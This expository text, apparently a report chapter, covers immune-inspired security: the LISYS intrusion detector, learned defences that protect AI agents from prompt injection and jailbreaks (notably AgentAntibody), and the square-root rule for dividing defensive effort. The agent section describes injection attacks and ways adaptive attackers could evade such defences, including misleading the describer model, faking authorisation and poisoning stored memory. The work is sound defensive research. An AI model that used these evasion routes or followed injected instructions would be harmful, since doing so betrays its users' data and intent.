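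LISYS doesn't block anything. A false alarm costs the operator some attention, but it doesn't cut anyone off from the network.

### Seven intrusions and a few false alarms

To test LISYS, Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days on a network of 50 computers in their department. They removed about 800,000, including traffic to web and file servers, because these servers constantly deal with new computers and so have no stable pattern of normal connections. The remaining connections contained 3,900 different strings. They also had logs of seven real intrusions on the same network. Most were attempts to find weaknesses, and in at least one the intruder compromised a computer.

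They ran 30 simulations, each with 30 days of normal traffic followed by the seven intrusions. LISYS detected all seven and raised 1.76 false alarms a day on average. At the time, specialists considered anything below ten a day very low. However, the simulation made the task easier by drawing normal traffic at random from the recorded connections, always in the same proportions, so normal behaviour never changed.

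Hofmeyr (1999), in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, reported an even lower figure, less than one false alarm a day. This was based on a rate of 0.3 a day, which came from one combination of settings on simulated traffic, with an operator who was always right. Many other settings produced between two and eight false alarms a day. Those runs also tested LISYS on artificial connections rather than on the seven real intrusions. It detected 23% of the artificial connections on first exposure and 74% on a second exposure ten days later. The improvement is good evidence that the memory detectors work, but the low false-alarm rate and the detection of real intrusions come from separate experiments.

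Hofmeyr's other results show how much the restraints reduce false alarms. On a week of real traffic without intrusions, detectors that raised an alarm after one match produced about 70 false alarms a day. Requiring ten matches reduced this to about eight. Adding the operator, who responded after a day, reduced it to about four, and an operator who answered within minutes would have reduced it to between two and three. In the later simulations, shortening the detectors' period of immaturity from four days to half a day raised the rate from 1.7 to 15 false alarms a day.

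### What later tests found

In *Revisiting LISYS* (2002), Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman retested the system with new data from six computers. To find out which parts mattered, they removed several, including the memory detectors and the operator. Most of the original settings still worked well. An immature period of three to four days and a threshold of ten matches again kept false alarms low. Broader detectors, with r = 10 instead of 12, did better than before, and Balthrop and colleagues said they didn't fully understand why.

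They then attacked the network with a free security scanner. LISYS clearly detected two of the five attacks in the first group, the second half of another group, and all of a third. Part of the problem was that LISYS saw only the opening message of each connection. According to an informal survey they cited, even a perfect detector with this limitation would find at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack. LISYS had therefore detected all seven intrusions in the first test partly because of which ones happened to occur.

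A year later, Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003) tested LISYS more thoroughly in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*. They ran the complete system on 62 days of traffic from a network of 17 machines, this time without removing most of the irregular traffic. They compared it with a much simpler program that memorised every connection from the first 30 days and flagged any connection it had not memorised.

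| Test | Normal traffic | What the program detected | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISYS, main test of 2000 | Simulated, from 50 computers | 7 of 7 intrusions | 1.76 |
| LISYS, lowest rate in the 1999 dissertation | Simulated, from the same network | 23% of artificial connections at first, 74% later | 0.3 |
| LISYS, 2003 | Recorded, from 17 machines | 61.4% of attack messages | 4.1 |
| Simple memorising program, 2003 | Recorded, from 17 machines | 97.7% of attack messages | 101.7 |

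One alarm may be enough to start an investigation, so a defender doesn't need to catch every message in an attack. By that standard LISYS did fairly well, flagging at least part of four of the five attacks in most runs. It missed the shortest attack, which had 12 messages, in 119 of 120 runs.

The comparison supports the immune system's restraints more than its method of detection. A simple program using a list of past connections flagged almost all the attack traffic. LISYS flagged much less but raised about one twenty-fourth as many false alarms. Glickman and colleagues also gave the simple program an activation threshold. This reduced its false alarms, but by the time they fell below ten a day, it was detecting far less than LISYS. So the threshold alone doesn't explain LISYS's advantage, and its broad matching and other mechanisms evidently contribute.

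LISYS also needed new settings for this network. Glickman and colleagues raised the threshold from 10 matches to 100 and lengthened the immature period from four days to 20. They needed only three trial runs to find these values, which is encouraging, but they still had to tune the system manually.

### Strings that no detector can match

A more basic objection is that some nonself strings can't have a detector at all. In the 16-bit example, 1101 is the only possible detector, because every other four-bit string agrees with some self string in two neighbouring positions. It matches eight of the 12 nonself strings but misses 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010. Any detector that matched one of those four would also match a self string, so the program would have discarded it.

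D’haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, called such strings holes and proved that they exist for a large class of matching rules. Adding more detectors doesn't remove them. Narrower detectors can reduce their number, but with the drawback already described. A system that never reacts to self therefore has to miss some things that resemble self.

LISYS reduces the problem by having each computer recode every string in its own way before comparing it with the detectors. Two strings that agree in neighbouring positions under one code may not do so under another, so different computers have different holes. When test connections closely resembled normal ones, this improved detection by up to a factor of three. Hofmeyr and Forrest suspect that something similar protects human populations. The molecules that display protein fragments to T cells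 vary from person to person, so one person's immune system may recognise a microbe that another's misses.

An informed attacker could still evade detectors of this kind, as the people who designed them acknowledged.

### Does the method scale?

In 2001, Kim and Bentley tried negative selection on network traffic encoded as strings of 33 symbols from an alphabet of ten. With r = 4, their program didn't find any valid detectors in a day. With r = 9, it found detectors easily, but not enough to cover nonself. They concluded that the algorithm had "severe scaling problems" and doubted whether anyone should use it to detect network intrusions.

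Balthrop and colleagues replied that the encoding and the choice of r were at fault. Lowering r by one makes a detector match about ten times as many strings when the encoding has ten symbols, but only twice as many when it has two. With ten symbols, a detector with r = 4 therefore matches roughly 100,000 times as many strings as one with r = 9, and Kim and Bentley had tried no values in between.

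According to the 1994 formulas, with r = 9 in this encoding, P is about 0.00000002, and a miss rate of 10% would take about 100 million detectors. So the failure was predictable, and two poorly chosen values of r don't show that the whole method fails. But Balthrop and colleagues didn't report a run with an intermediate value on the same data. Their reply shows that Kim and Bentley's conclusion was too strong, but not that negative selection would have worked on that data.

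The exponential number of candidates is also less of an obstacle than it was in 1994. Guessing detectors at random causes the problem, and D’haeseleer and colleagues described much more efficient ways to construct them. By 2002, according to Balthrop and colleagues, several algorithms could generate detectors in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the size of the input. These algorithms apply to the rule of r neighbouring positions and to a self that doesn't change. For live traffic, where LISYS replaces detectors one by one, Balthrop and colleagues found that random guessing worked well enough.

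However, faster algorithms don't fill the holes or supply a complete sample of self. Hofmeyr estimated that it would take about 300 days to see every normal connection on his 50 computers at least once, and concluded that, for practical purposes, new harmless connections would always turn up. When he added a second part of the department's network, which roughly doubled the number of different normal connections, false alarms rose by about half. How many false alarms a larger system could tolerate depends on how rare real attacks are.

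### Normal behaviour that changes

Even a complete sample would go out of date, because people install new software, change their habits and connect new machines. Kim and colleagues give this as the main reason detectors of unusual activity produced so many false alarms.

In an extreme test, Hofmeyr prepared the detectors on one week of traffic, which contained 869 different normal connections, then ran LISYS on simulated traffic with 3,900. At first it raised about 3,000 false alarms a day. As LISYS deleted the detectors that caused them and trained new ones, the rate fell to 50 a day after a week and to about 10 after three weeks. The system adapted without anyone retraining it, but an operator who received 3,000 messages on the first day might well have switched it off.

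The way LISYS adapts depends on normal activity being frequent and harmful activity being rare. That was a reasonable assumption for intrusions on a university network in the 1990s, but it's less reasonable for some threats to society. Spam and attempted fraud are common, so a detector that treated common things as self would ignore them.

A shorter immature period lets LISYS adapt faster, but it causes more false alarms because each new detector is exposed to normal traffic for less time. A longer period leaves more detectors immature, and immature detectors do no detection. In the main test, 23% of the detectors were immature at any given time.

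### Looking for damage instead

These problems arise partly from looking for unfamiliar things. An alternative, based on Matzinger's danger theory, is to respond to damage. Hofmeyr and Forrest cited her work and, for their purposes, defined nonself as only those foreign things that harm the body. But the detectors in LISYS respond to any unfamiliar connection, and only the operator can judge whether it is harmful.

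Hofmeyr and Forrest regarded the operator as a crude first version of the second signal. They thought the system itself should ideally generate this signal automatically when it was damaged. They were considering a separate program that would look for intrusions inside each computer, and they suggested that a loss of performance could also serve as the signal.

Kim and colleagues describe a later system, ADENOIDS, in which one detector looks for clear evidence of an intrusion, such as a violation of the security policy. A second detector starts looking for unusual behaviour only after the first finds such evidence. The system then extracts a signature of the attack, refines it and stores it. Kim and colleagues don't classify ADENOIDS under danger theory, but the sequence is close to Matzinger's, because unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't set off the second detector.

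Relying on danger signals should prevent many false alarms about harmless novelties. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as damage, and the response can't begin until some has occurred. Damage is also often hard to measure. An overloaded server slows down, but a thief may copy a file without affecting performance. Manipulated voters don't produce a signal like the uric acid that injured cells release. Danger signals would therefore help most with attacks that quickly disrupt something people already measure.

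### Where the field stands

The early work didn't lead directly to widely used products. In 2002 Balthrop and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet built an immune-inspired network detector of industrial strength. In 2008 Kim and colleagues listed seven requirements for a good intrusion detector, including that it should adapt, cope with large amounts of data and place little burden on the computers it protects. No existing system met all seven. Most commercial products searched for known attacks, because this produced very few false alarms. Kim and colleagues were more positive about artificial immune systems in general, writing that many had matched or beaten existing statistical methods in uses that included fraud detection and document classification.

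Negative selection seems to have remained mainly a research method. The recent proposals for societal defence don't build detectors from random strings to fill the space around self. Nouri's grid monitor and the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's sensors would describe self directly.

Despite LISYS's immunological vocabulary, Glickman and colleagues describe its core as a modified form of nearest-neighbour classification, a standard technique that judges a new case by the most similar stored example. They also point out that a program can store normal examples instead of negative detectors, so negative selection isn't strictly necessary.

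The best remaining argument for negative detectors is that they suit defences spread over many computers. If each computer instead stores part of the list of normal connections, one that sees an unfamiliar connection has to check with all the others before raising an alarm, because the connection might be on any of their lists. If one computer fails, the others start raising false alarms about the normal connections that only it had stored. A computer with negative detectors can raise an alarm alone, and if it fails, the network misses a few more attacks but raises no extra false alarms.

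## Do defences that learn from attacks protect today's AI agents?

The network detector LISYS compared short strings of bits. An AI agent reads emails, documents and web pages, where a prompt injection may be a polite sentence that looks like any other request. To use past attacks to recognise new ones, a defence for agents has to compare the actions requested in different passages, regardless of wording. Language models can do this, though imperfectly.

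*Rapid Response* (Alwin Peng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to protect chatbots by learning from attacks. No known defence stopped every jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, so Peng and colleagues proposed blocking each new kind soon after it appeared. Their best method took one example of each kind, had a model write many variations on it, and trained a filter on the results. The filter cut successful jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240 for the kinds it had seen, and by more than 15 for less similar ones. Generating variations resembles the way B cells mutate their antibody genes, although B cells vary the detector rather than the attack.

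Later defences for agents share this aim but do not always use the same method. WARD (2026) still trains a guard model against attacks. AgentAntibody (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps written records of the attacks it has encountered and checks them before the agent acts, which requires no training.

### How AgentAntibody recognises an attack

Suppose a user tells an agent to handle requests for a quarterly financial report, and someone at another company emails to ask for it. The user wants to approve any disclosure outside the company but has never said so. A defence that checks each action against the stated task would allow the agent to send the report, because doing so fits the user's request and uses the expected tool. Weng and colleagues call the unstated rule a latent boundary, and they want the agent to learn it from experience.

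A language model first picks out every passage in the email that could affect what the agent does, without yet judging which are harmful. It describes each passage by its intent (to make the agent disclose internal material), its mechanism (presenting the disclosure as a routine step) and its effect on the user's goal (advancing it, while exploiting the fact that the user didn't say who may receive the report). The model stores names, addresses and file titles separately, so the description would also fit another report or company.

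The program then compares this description with its stored "antibodies". Each antibody is a written record that contains a similar description, some conditions that should hold in a real attack, some exclusions, a threshold and a response. A quick search discards the clearly irrelevant antibodies. For each of the others, a model rates from 0 to 1 how well the intent (sᵢ), the mechanism (sₘ) and the effect on the goal (s₉) correspond. The confidence in a match is:

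C = (sᵢ + sₘ + s₉)/3 × G

G is 0 if any exclusion applies. Otherwise it is the share of the antibody's conditions that hold. In a worked example of the report request, the ratings are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00, both conditions hold and no exclusion applies, so C is 0.92, above the antibody's threshold of 0.75. If the user had explicitly approved the disclosure, an exclusion would have reduced C to 0, however close the resemblance.

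A match triggers the response stored in that antibody. The program may remove a passage, block one action, change the agent's plan or ask the user. Here the agent finds the report, holds back the one email and asks whether to send it, while continuing the rest of its work.

### How it learns from mistakes

If an attack succeeds without matching any antibody, the user can mark the harmful action, and the program writes a new antibody from the passage that caused the action. If an antibody matched but didn't stop the attack, the program strengthens the response and may lower the antibody's threshold a little. When the user reports a false alarm, the program narrows the antibody by adding an exclusion, tightening the description or raising the threshold.

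Often the user will say nothing. The program then treats a block as weak evidence and leaves the response and the threshold unchanged, because otherwise it would be using its own decision as proof that the decision was correct.

Before saving any change, the program removes specific names and addresses from the part of the antibody used for recognition. After a successful attack, it also checks that the antibody would recognise a reworded version of that attack. Finally, it replays the event that prompted the change. If a check fails, the program leaves the stored antibodies unchanged.

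### What the tests found

Weng and colleagues tested AgentAntibody with four inexpensive models on three benchmarks. They used the popular AgentDojo and also AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in which the agent often needs to follow helpful instructions from third parties. They built the third benchmark, LatentBoundaryBench, from 160 attacks and 40 harmless requests. Its agents handle documents or payments, and each attack crosses one of four unstated boundaries, for example by having the agent pay a new recipient without confirmation.

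The three benchmarks had nine agent roles in total. Each role had its own memory and faced 80 attacks in sequence. The program learned from an attack only after the benchmark had scored it, so every score shows how well earlier lessons applied to a new attack.

The agents started with no antibodies, and on average 35.0% of the first five attacks succeeded. Across all 80 attacks the rate was 6.1%, which means about 4% of the last 75 succeeded. By the end, the program had stored an average of 2.44 antibodies, and 89.9% of encounters reused an existing one.

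These averages seem to come largely from GPT-4o-mini, because two of the three final rates match that model's. Without a defence, attacks on it succeeded in 47% of cases on AgentDojo, 59% on AgentDyn and 99% on LatentBoundaryBench, so the improvement is large. Gemini-3.1-Flash learned less well, and 12% of the last 50 attacks on AgentDyn still succeeded against it. GPT-5.4-mini was already harder to attack on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time without a defence and 2.8% with one.

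The small number of antibodies suggests that abstract descriptions transfer from case to case, and also that the attacks in each sequence were alike. On LatentBoundaryBench, each role's 80 attacks crossed only two boundaries, so two or three good antibodies could cover all of them.

### Comparison with other defences

A defence can stop every attack by blocking everything the agent does, so Weng and colleagues scored defences on both security and usefulness. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks that fail and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes while under attack, so it is low if either share is low.

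The comparison included four rival defences. ToolFilter limits the agent to the tools a task needs, DRIFT checks departures from a planned sequence of actions, and InjecGuard is a trained detector. MELON repeats the agent's work with the user's request masked and compares the two sets of actions. The table shows averages over the four models. The last column applies the same formula to the published results for undefended agents.

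| Benchmark | AgentAntibody | Best rival | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 79.0% | 70.4% (ToolFilter) | about 60% |
| AgentDyn | 68.6% | 41.4% (MELON) | about 55% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | 95.7% | 13.2% (InjecGuard) | about 13% |
| Average of all three | 81.1% | 36.6% (MELON) | about 43% |

AgentAntibody scored 81.1%, against 36.6% for the best rival defence. It also comfortably beat an agent with no defence, which is the better comparison because adding a defence can lower an agent's score. Agents with MELON, for example, scored lower than undefended ones. MELON stopped nearly all the attacks on LatentBoundaryBench, but the agents it protected completed fewer than 6% of their legitimate tasks.

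The rivals also had very little chance on LatentBoundaryBench, because success depended on rules they hadn't been told and they received no feedback to learn them from. AgentAntibody could receive up to ten labelled misses and ten labelled false alarms for each role. Without this benchmark, AgentAntibody averages about 74%, undefended agents about 58% and MELON about 51%.

That is still a clear advantage, but Weng and colleagues didn't test a rival that received the same feedback, or an agent whose user had written the rules down. Their own benchmark had only four rules, and a user who can recognise a violation can probably state the rule behind it. AgentAntibody would be most valuable where users can't foresee what they will object to.

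### Which parts of the design matter

Weng and colleagues also removed one feature at a time. The reported figures match the results for GPT-4o-mini.

When the program stored only the exact words of each attack, without an abstract description, every attack on LatentBoundaryBench succeeded, and the attack success rate on AgentDyn rose from 11.7% to 27.5%. Remembering exact wording therefore does little to stop an attacker who rephrases.

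Another version recognised attacks in the same way but abandoned the whole task after a match. It stopped at least as many attacks, but the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed fell from 99.0% to 21.0% on LatentBoundaryBench and from 57.5% to 13.8% on AgentDojo. Most of the system's usefulness therefore comes from limiting its response to a match.

Freezing antibodies after the program created them mattered less, raising attack success from 3.8% to 6.1% on AgentDojo and from 11.7% to 18.7% on AgentDyn. The program evidently learns mostly by writing new antibodies, and refining them later helps modestly.

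### False alarms

The closest measure of false alarms in these results is the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking. With AgentAntibody, this share fell from about 83% to 77% on AgentDojo and hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. Each model faced only 40 to 60 harmless tasks per benchmark, so small differences could be due to chance. An agent can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the defence.

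A second version of AgentAntibody gives broader protection by starting with a set of antibodies, which Weng and colleagues call a vaccine. Three experienced users who hadn't seen the attacks each wrote three antibodies per role from general knowledge. The vaccine worked immediately, and after 80 attacks only 2.0% had succeeded. But on AgentDyn, agents with the vaccine completed only about 52% of harmless tasks, compared with 63% for undefended agents. The users' general rules presumably blocked some of the helpful third-party instructions that AgentDyn contains.

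### Attackers who adapt

The attacks came from fixed collections, and no attacker studied the defence and changed tactics. The attacks' falling success rate therefore shows only that the defence improved against attackers who didn't adapt, which is a serious limitation for a system meant to improve through conflict.

An attacker who knows how the defence works could try to defeat it in at least two ways. The program that describes suspicious passages is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so the text might mislead it. A single exclusion also cancels a match completely, so an attacker who can make an action look authorised could avoid detection. On LatentBoundaryBench, the agent got facts from a trusted source, such as whether it had paid a recipient before. An agent without such a source may have to rely on claims in messages.

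Attackers could also corrupt the memory. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which three planted records were enough to control an agent's choice of tools more than 70% of the time. AgentAntibody's checks make it harder for an attacker to plant a rule directly, but they depend on the user's labels being right. If an attacker persuaded a user to report a justified block as a false alarm, AgentAntibody could learn to let similar attacks through. The tests couldn't reveal this weakness, because the benchmark's scoring program supplied the labels.

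### Designs with less evidence

Shen and colleagues propose a much larger defence than AgentAntibody, with six layers ranging from secure hardware to networks in which agents share what they have learned. Their "vaccines" can be written rules or small changes to a model's internals. People can easily read and withdraw the rules, but a sophisticated attack may get around them. Changes to the internals should resist such attacks better, but they are harder to engineer and may be too specific to one attack to work against others.

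The most useful idea in this design is to test each vaccine before release. A "Thymus Simulator" would try the vaccine on a collection of harmless agent behaviour and reject it if it blocked more than a set share, typically 1% to 5%. This is negative selection again, and it still needs a good sample of self. Even at 1%, the vaccine would wrongly block about one in every 100 harmless actions an agent takes.

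Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet run large-scale experiments. They also warn that constant self-checking may be too slow for some uses, and that strong defences may speed up the evolution of attacks, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Their equations for how attacks spread among agents also need correcting, because an agent whose vaccine wears off disappears from the model instead of becoming vulnerable again.

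*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) presents a prototype that copies the immune system's second signal. The program flags an agent only if the agent's behaviour departs from its baseline and separate evidence, such as a failed test or a person's report, confirms the problem. In 100 simulated runs, the program detected every compromised agent and raised false alarms in 0.4% of harmless cases.

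These figures are weak evidence about real attacks. Banu represented agents by statistics such as response time and vocabulary, then shifted those statistics to simulate an agent under an attacker's control. Banu accepts that the exercise checks whether the code works as designed and doesn't estimate failure rates in use. The second signal is also weaker than it sounds, because a repeated anomaly counts as confirmation. A harmless but lasting change in an agent's behaviour could therefore supply both signals.

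Banu's better-supported idea involves no learning. The software labels each message by the channel it arrived through, and an agent may take certain actions only on instructions from trusted channels. Nothing an attacker writes in an email can then raise the email's level of trust. Banu proves this, assuming the attacker can't get into a trusted channel. A low-trust message may still confuse the agent, and the rule doesn't help when a trusted tool passes on something harmful. Banu reports that in tests of injection detection, the prototype raised few false alarms but missed many attacks.

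*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the immune system comparison to how developers train models, in an approach it calls "safe-by-coevolution". A fast model would filter obvious threats, a slower one would reason about difficult cases, and an automated attacker would keep testing both. The defence would improve as the attacker improved. *R2AI* is a position paper and doesn't test this design.

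Its safety argument works by induction. If developers can build one safe system, and every update turns a safe system into another safe system, then all later systems are safe. The logic is valid, but the second assumption contains nearly everything that needs proving. If each update had a 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that 100 updates in a row would do so would be only about 37%. Sun and colleagues expect some risks to exceed the safeguards, so they include a procedure for halting and resetting the system, which would be unnecessary if their second assumption held.

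### What the immune idea adds to machine learning

AgentAntibody stores labelled cases, uses a language model to generalise from them and adjusts its thresholds after mistakes. It doesn't produce detectors at random, and its antibodies don't compete to multiply. Other researchers had already built agents that keep written lessons from experience, without reference to immunity. AgentAntibody resembles LISYS, whose core was also a fairly standard method described in biological terms.

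The comparison with immune systems may still have led Weng and colleagues to good choices. They separated recognition from response, kept the response small and let false alarms permanently change the system's memory. But an engineer could have reached the same design by asking how to protect users without interrupting their work.

AgentAntibody might benefit from copying the immune system more closely. It checks a new antibody against the event that prompted it, but it doesn't check it against a collection of earlier harmless actions, which the Thymus Simulator would do. It also uses confirmation differently from the body. A user's confirmation controls what the program learns, but a stored antibody can act on a match without further confirmation. That is tolerable when the program usually responds by asking the user a question, but it would be riskier if the response were to shut something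 down.

### From one user's agent to a society

The results support using learned defences in individual agents. If many people used such agents, society would become somewhat harder to attack, even if the agents shared nothing with one another.

They are much weaker evidence for a single defence that learns on behalf of everyone. AgentAntibody has one user, whose wishes define what counts as self, so a block is a false alarm if that user says it is. Members of a society disagree about which disclosures, payments and messages are acceptable, and Weng and colleagues stress that the same action may suit one user and not another. An antibody that is right for one person may therefore cause false alarms for another.

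Feedback would also be slower and less complete than in the tests, where correct labels arrived after each attack, up to the limit of ten. Victims of fraud may take months to notice it, and people who believe a piece of propaganda may never report it. A defence that creates new antibodies only after confirmed misses would therefore learn slowly from fraud and would learn nothing from propaganda that goes unreported.

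The damage from a missed attack also matters. Losing a document or a payment is acceptable when the lesson prevents dozens of later losses. But Sun and colleagues point out that living systems can tolerate individual failures, whereas advanced AI might cause an irreversible catastrophe. Learning from misses therefore suits only the smaller threats.

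## How should a defender divide effort between known and unknown threats?

A defender who can't risk learning about every threat from a successful attack has to prepare for some threats before they appear, which leaves less effort for the ones that arrive every day. The body has the same problem. It can carry only a limited number of lymphocytes, so each cell that recognises one microbe takes the place of a cell that could have recognised another. A group of physicists has worked out mathematically how best to divide the cells among microbes.

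### The square-root rule

Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014), in *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, modelled how a body should prepare for infection when the likelihood of each microbe is known but the next one to infect it is not. In their model, an infection does more harm the longer it goes unrecognised. They looked for the mix of receptors that minimises the average harm.

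The simplest case takes a few lines. Let Qᵢ be the share of attacks that come from threat i, and pᵢ the share of effort the defender spends on it. Suppose that the time to detection is inversely proportional to the effort, and that harm is proportional to that time. The average harm is then:

H = Q₁/p₁ + Q₂/p₂ + Q₃/p₃ + …

The shares of effort must add up to 1. Moving a little effort to threat i reduces harm at the rate Qᵢ/pᵢ². In the best division this rate is the same for every threat, because otherwise the defender could gain by moving effort from a threat with a low rate to one with a high rate. So pᵢ² is proportional to Qᵢ, and:

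pᵢ = √Qᵢ / (√Q₁ + √Q₂ + √Q₃ + …)

Suppose three threats make up 81%, 18% and 1% of attacks. The square roots of these shares are 0.9, 0.424 and 0.1, which add up to 1.424, so the best shares of effort are about 63%, 30% and 7%. The table compares this division with two that are more obvious. One unit of delay is the time detection would take if the defender spent all the effort on a single threat.

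| Threat's share of attacks | Equal effort | Proportional effort | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 33% | 81% | 63% |
| 18% | 33% | 18% | 30% |
| 1% | 33% | 1% | 7% |
| Average delay | 3.0 units | 3.0 units | 2.0 units |

Dividing effort in proportion to how common each threat is works no better than ignoring the frequencies. It finds the common threat quickly but takes 100 units to find the rare one, compared with 14 under the square-root rule. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, independently found that screening travellers in proportion to their estimated risk is likewise no more efficient than choosing them at random. Scientific American's *Face Value* explains that under the square-root rule, someone nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist gets three times as many checks.

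The immune model measures delay in encounters between the microbe and the body's receptors, not in hours. Microbes multiply, so both the harm and the number of encounters grow exponentially with time. If they grow at the same rate, harm is proportional to the number of encounters, and the square-root rule follows.

### Harm that speeds up or levels off

If harm grows as the delay raised to the power α, the best share of effort for each threat is proportional to Q^(1/(1+α)). When α = 1, this is the square-root rule. The faster harm grows, the more effort should go to rare threats, and for very large α, effort should be split almost equally among threats.

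| How harm grows with delay | Effort on the 81% threat | On the 18% threat | On the 1% threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its logarithm (very slowly) | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| In proportion to it | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| With its square | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| In proportion at first, levelling off at about 10 units | 72% | 28% | 0% |

In the last row, the defender does better to give up on detecting the rare threat and use the effort elsewhere. Under the square-root rule, detection would take about 14 units on average, and most of the damage would already be done by then. Someone who steals a customer database does most of the harm when he copies it, so a slow search for very rare thefts may be worth little. By contrast, when a malicious program copies itself, each hour of delay adds more damage than the one before.

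In the model, a threat's weight is its frequency multiplied by its harmfulness, so a rare but deadly infection such as anthrax can count for as much as the common cold. If the 1% threat did 25 times as much harm per unit of delay as the others, its share of effort under the square-root rule would rise from 7% to 27%.

### One detector for several threats

So far we have assumed that each threat needs its own detector. Suppose the rare 1% of attacks comes from 100 different threats, each making up 0.01% of all attacks. The square root of 0.0001 is 0.01, and 100 of these add up to 1, so the rare threats together should now get 43% of the effort. Average harm rises from 2.0 to 5.4 units, even though attacks are no more frequent.

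A single detector that recognised all 100 threats would bring the harm back down to 2.0. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth having as long as it was more than a hundredth as good at finding each threat as a dedicated detector. Since there are so many possible unknown threats, this is a strong argument for general defences against them.

Real receptors bind more than one antigen. When Mayer and colleagues included this in their model, the best repertoire became a limited set of receptor types, spaced so that their ranges cover the possible microbes with little overlap. Two individuals with slightly different histories should have largely different receptors but nearly the same coverage. If one receptor's range is wide enough compared with the spread of microbes, the best repertoire has only one type.

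However, the model doesn't include the need to avoid the body's own molecules, so it ignores the false alarms that broad detectors cause.

Competition between immune cells can produce the best division of effort without central calculation. During clonal selection, lymphocytes that bind the same antigen compete for it. If the stimulus each cell receives falls with the square of the number of competitors, the populations settle at the sizes given by the square-root rule. Security analysts could do something similar if each worked wherever another hour would prevent the most harm, but to find where that is, they would still need to know how often each threat occurs.

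### The frequency of something that has never happened

A threat nobody has seen has a recorded frequency of zero, so any of these formulas would give it no effort. *How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by treating immunity as a form of Bayesian learning, in which new evidence adjusts an earlier estimate. In this model, the body starts with a small count for every possible microbe, adds one each time it meets that microbe, and lets the counts drift back towards their starting values as the surroundings change. A microbe's estimated frequency is its count divided by the total. An unseen microbe keeps its small starting count, so it always gets some protection.

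There may be between 100,000 and 10 million kinds of antigen to tell apart, far more than one person will meet, so it isn't obvious that a body could learn anything useful this way. Mayer and colleagues propose that it can because only a few kinds are present at any time. In their model, the expected harm from an infection falls by about half once the body has had roughly as many encounters as there are kinds present. A society could learn in the same way if attackers used only a few of the possible methods at a time.

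By middle age, memory cells make up about half of a person's repertoire, so the body divides its effort roughly evenly between threats it has met before and everything else. That split isn't a target for a society, because in the model it depends mainly on how fast harm grows with delay (α). The observed half corresponds to α ≈ 0.5, but Mayer and colleagues inferred that value from the share, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the theory.

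The better-tested part is that the first encounter with a microbe should increase protection greatly and later ones much less. Among people who received a booster against H5N1 influenza, those with few antibodies beforehand gained the most, which fits this pattern. In simulations where every encounter multiplied the matching cells by 30, memory of a few recurrent microbes soon took up most of the repertoire, and the body did much worse against everything else. Organisations can make the same mistake if they expand their defences by the same proportion after each repeat of a familiar attack.

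Good probability estimates are hard to get for deliberate attacks. Press's rule requires accurate probabilities, which Scientific American calls "a tall order", and *Efficient Resource Allocation under Adversary Attacks* (2025) notes that defenders can rarely know the statistics of attacks in advance.

The square-root rule is fairly robust to such errors. If the defender in the example believes the rarest threat makes up 0.1% of attacks when the true figure is 1%, average harm rises by only about 10%. Under proportional effort, the same mistake quadruples average harm. But no rule can help against a threat unless the defender has thought of it or has a detector broad enough to cover it.

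### Fixed, learned and inherited defences

After deciding how much effort a threat deserves, a defender still has to choose what kind of defence to build. *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2015) compares populations of organisms that use different defences to find which grows fastest in the long run. The paper describes each pathogen by how often it is present and how long it tends to stay.

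A strong permanent defence costs something in every generation, even when the pathogen is absent. A learned defence costs almost nothing until it's needed, but then it responds late and some harm gets through. In the main version of the model, the costs are as follows:

| Defence | Cost when the pathogen is present | Cost when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Learned, with minimal upkeep | 1.8 | 0 |
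| Fixed, at full strength | 1 | 1 |

For pathogens that come and go quickly, these assumptions imply that the learned defence is best if the pathogen is present less than about 38% of the time, and the fixed defence if it is present more than about 71% of the time. In between, the best strategy is to maintain a moderate defence and strengthen it during an infection. Mayer and colleagues identify the learned defence with adaptive immunity, the fixed defence with innate immunity, and the intermediate one with cells such as natural killer cells, which are innate but become more or less numerous with experience.

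Other strategies work better against pathogens that persist for many generations. If such a pathogen is common, only some of the population should carry the defence, with offspring gaining or losing it at random, so that some members are always suited to the conditions. If it is rare, organisms should acquire protection when they meet it and pass that protection to their offspring. Bacteria do this with CRISPR, which stores pieces of a virus's DNA in the bacterium's genome, where its descendants inherit them. Human societies can pass on learned defences far more easily than human bodies can, for example through software updates or building codes.

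The percentages depend on the assumed costs and can't be applied directly to a society. The order of the strategies is more reliable. When Mayer and colleagues halved all the costs or raised them by half, the boundaries moved but the order stayed the same. Simulated populations of only 1,000 gave similar results.

### Screening DNA orders

Many of the large companies that make DNA to order already screen requested sequences, as Nouri recommends, and also check the customer. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA synthesis as one of the few points where a design made with AI's help must enter the physical world. These checks are a fixed safeguard because they run on every order, whether or not anyone is planning an attack.

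Attacks with engineered pathogens are extremely rare, which on its own would favour a learned defence. But a learned defence lets some harm through before it works, and in a pandemic that harm could be enormous. If that harm were 1,000 times the yearly cost of DNA screening, and screening stopped every such attack, then screening would be worth its cost if the chance of an attack exceeded one in 1,000 a year. Attackers will also probably continue to need physical DNA, so screening it shouldn't soon become useless.

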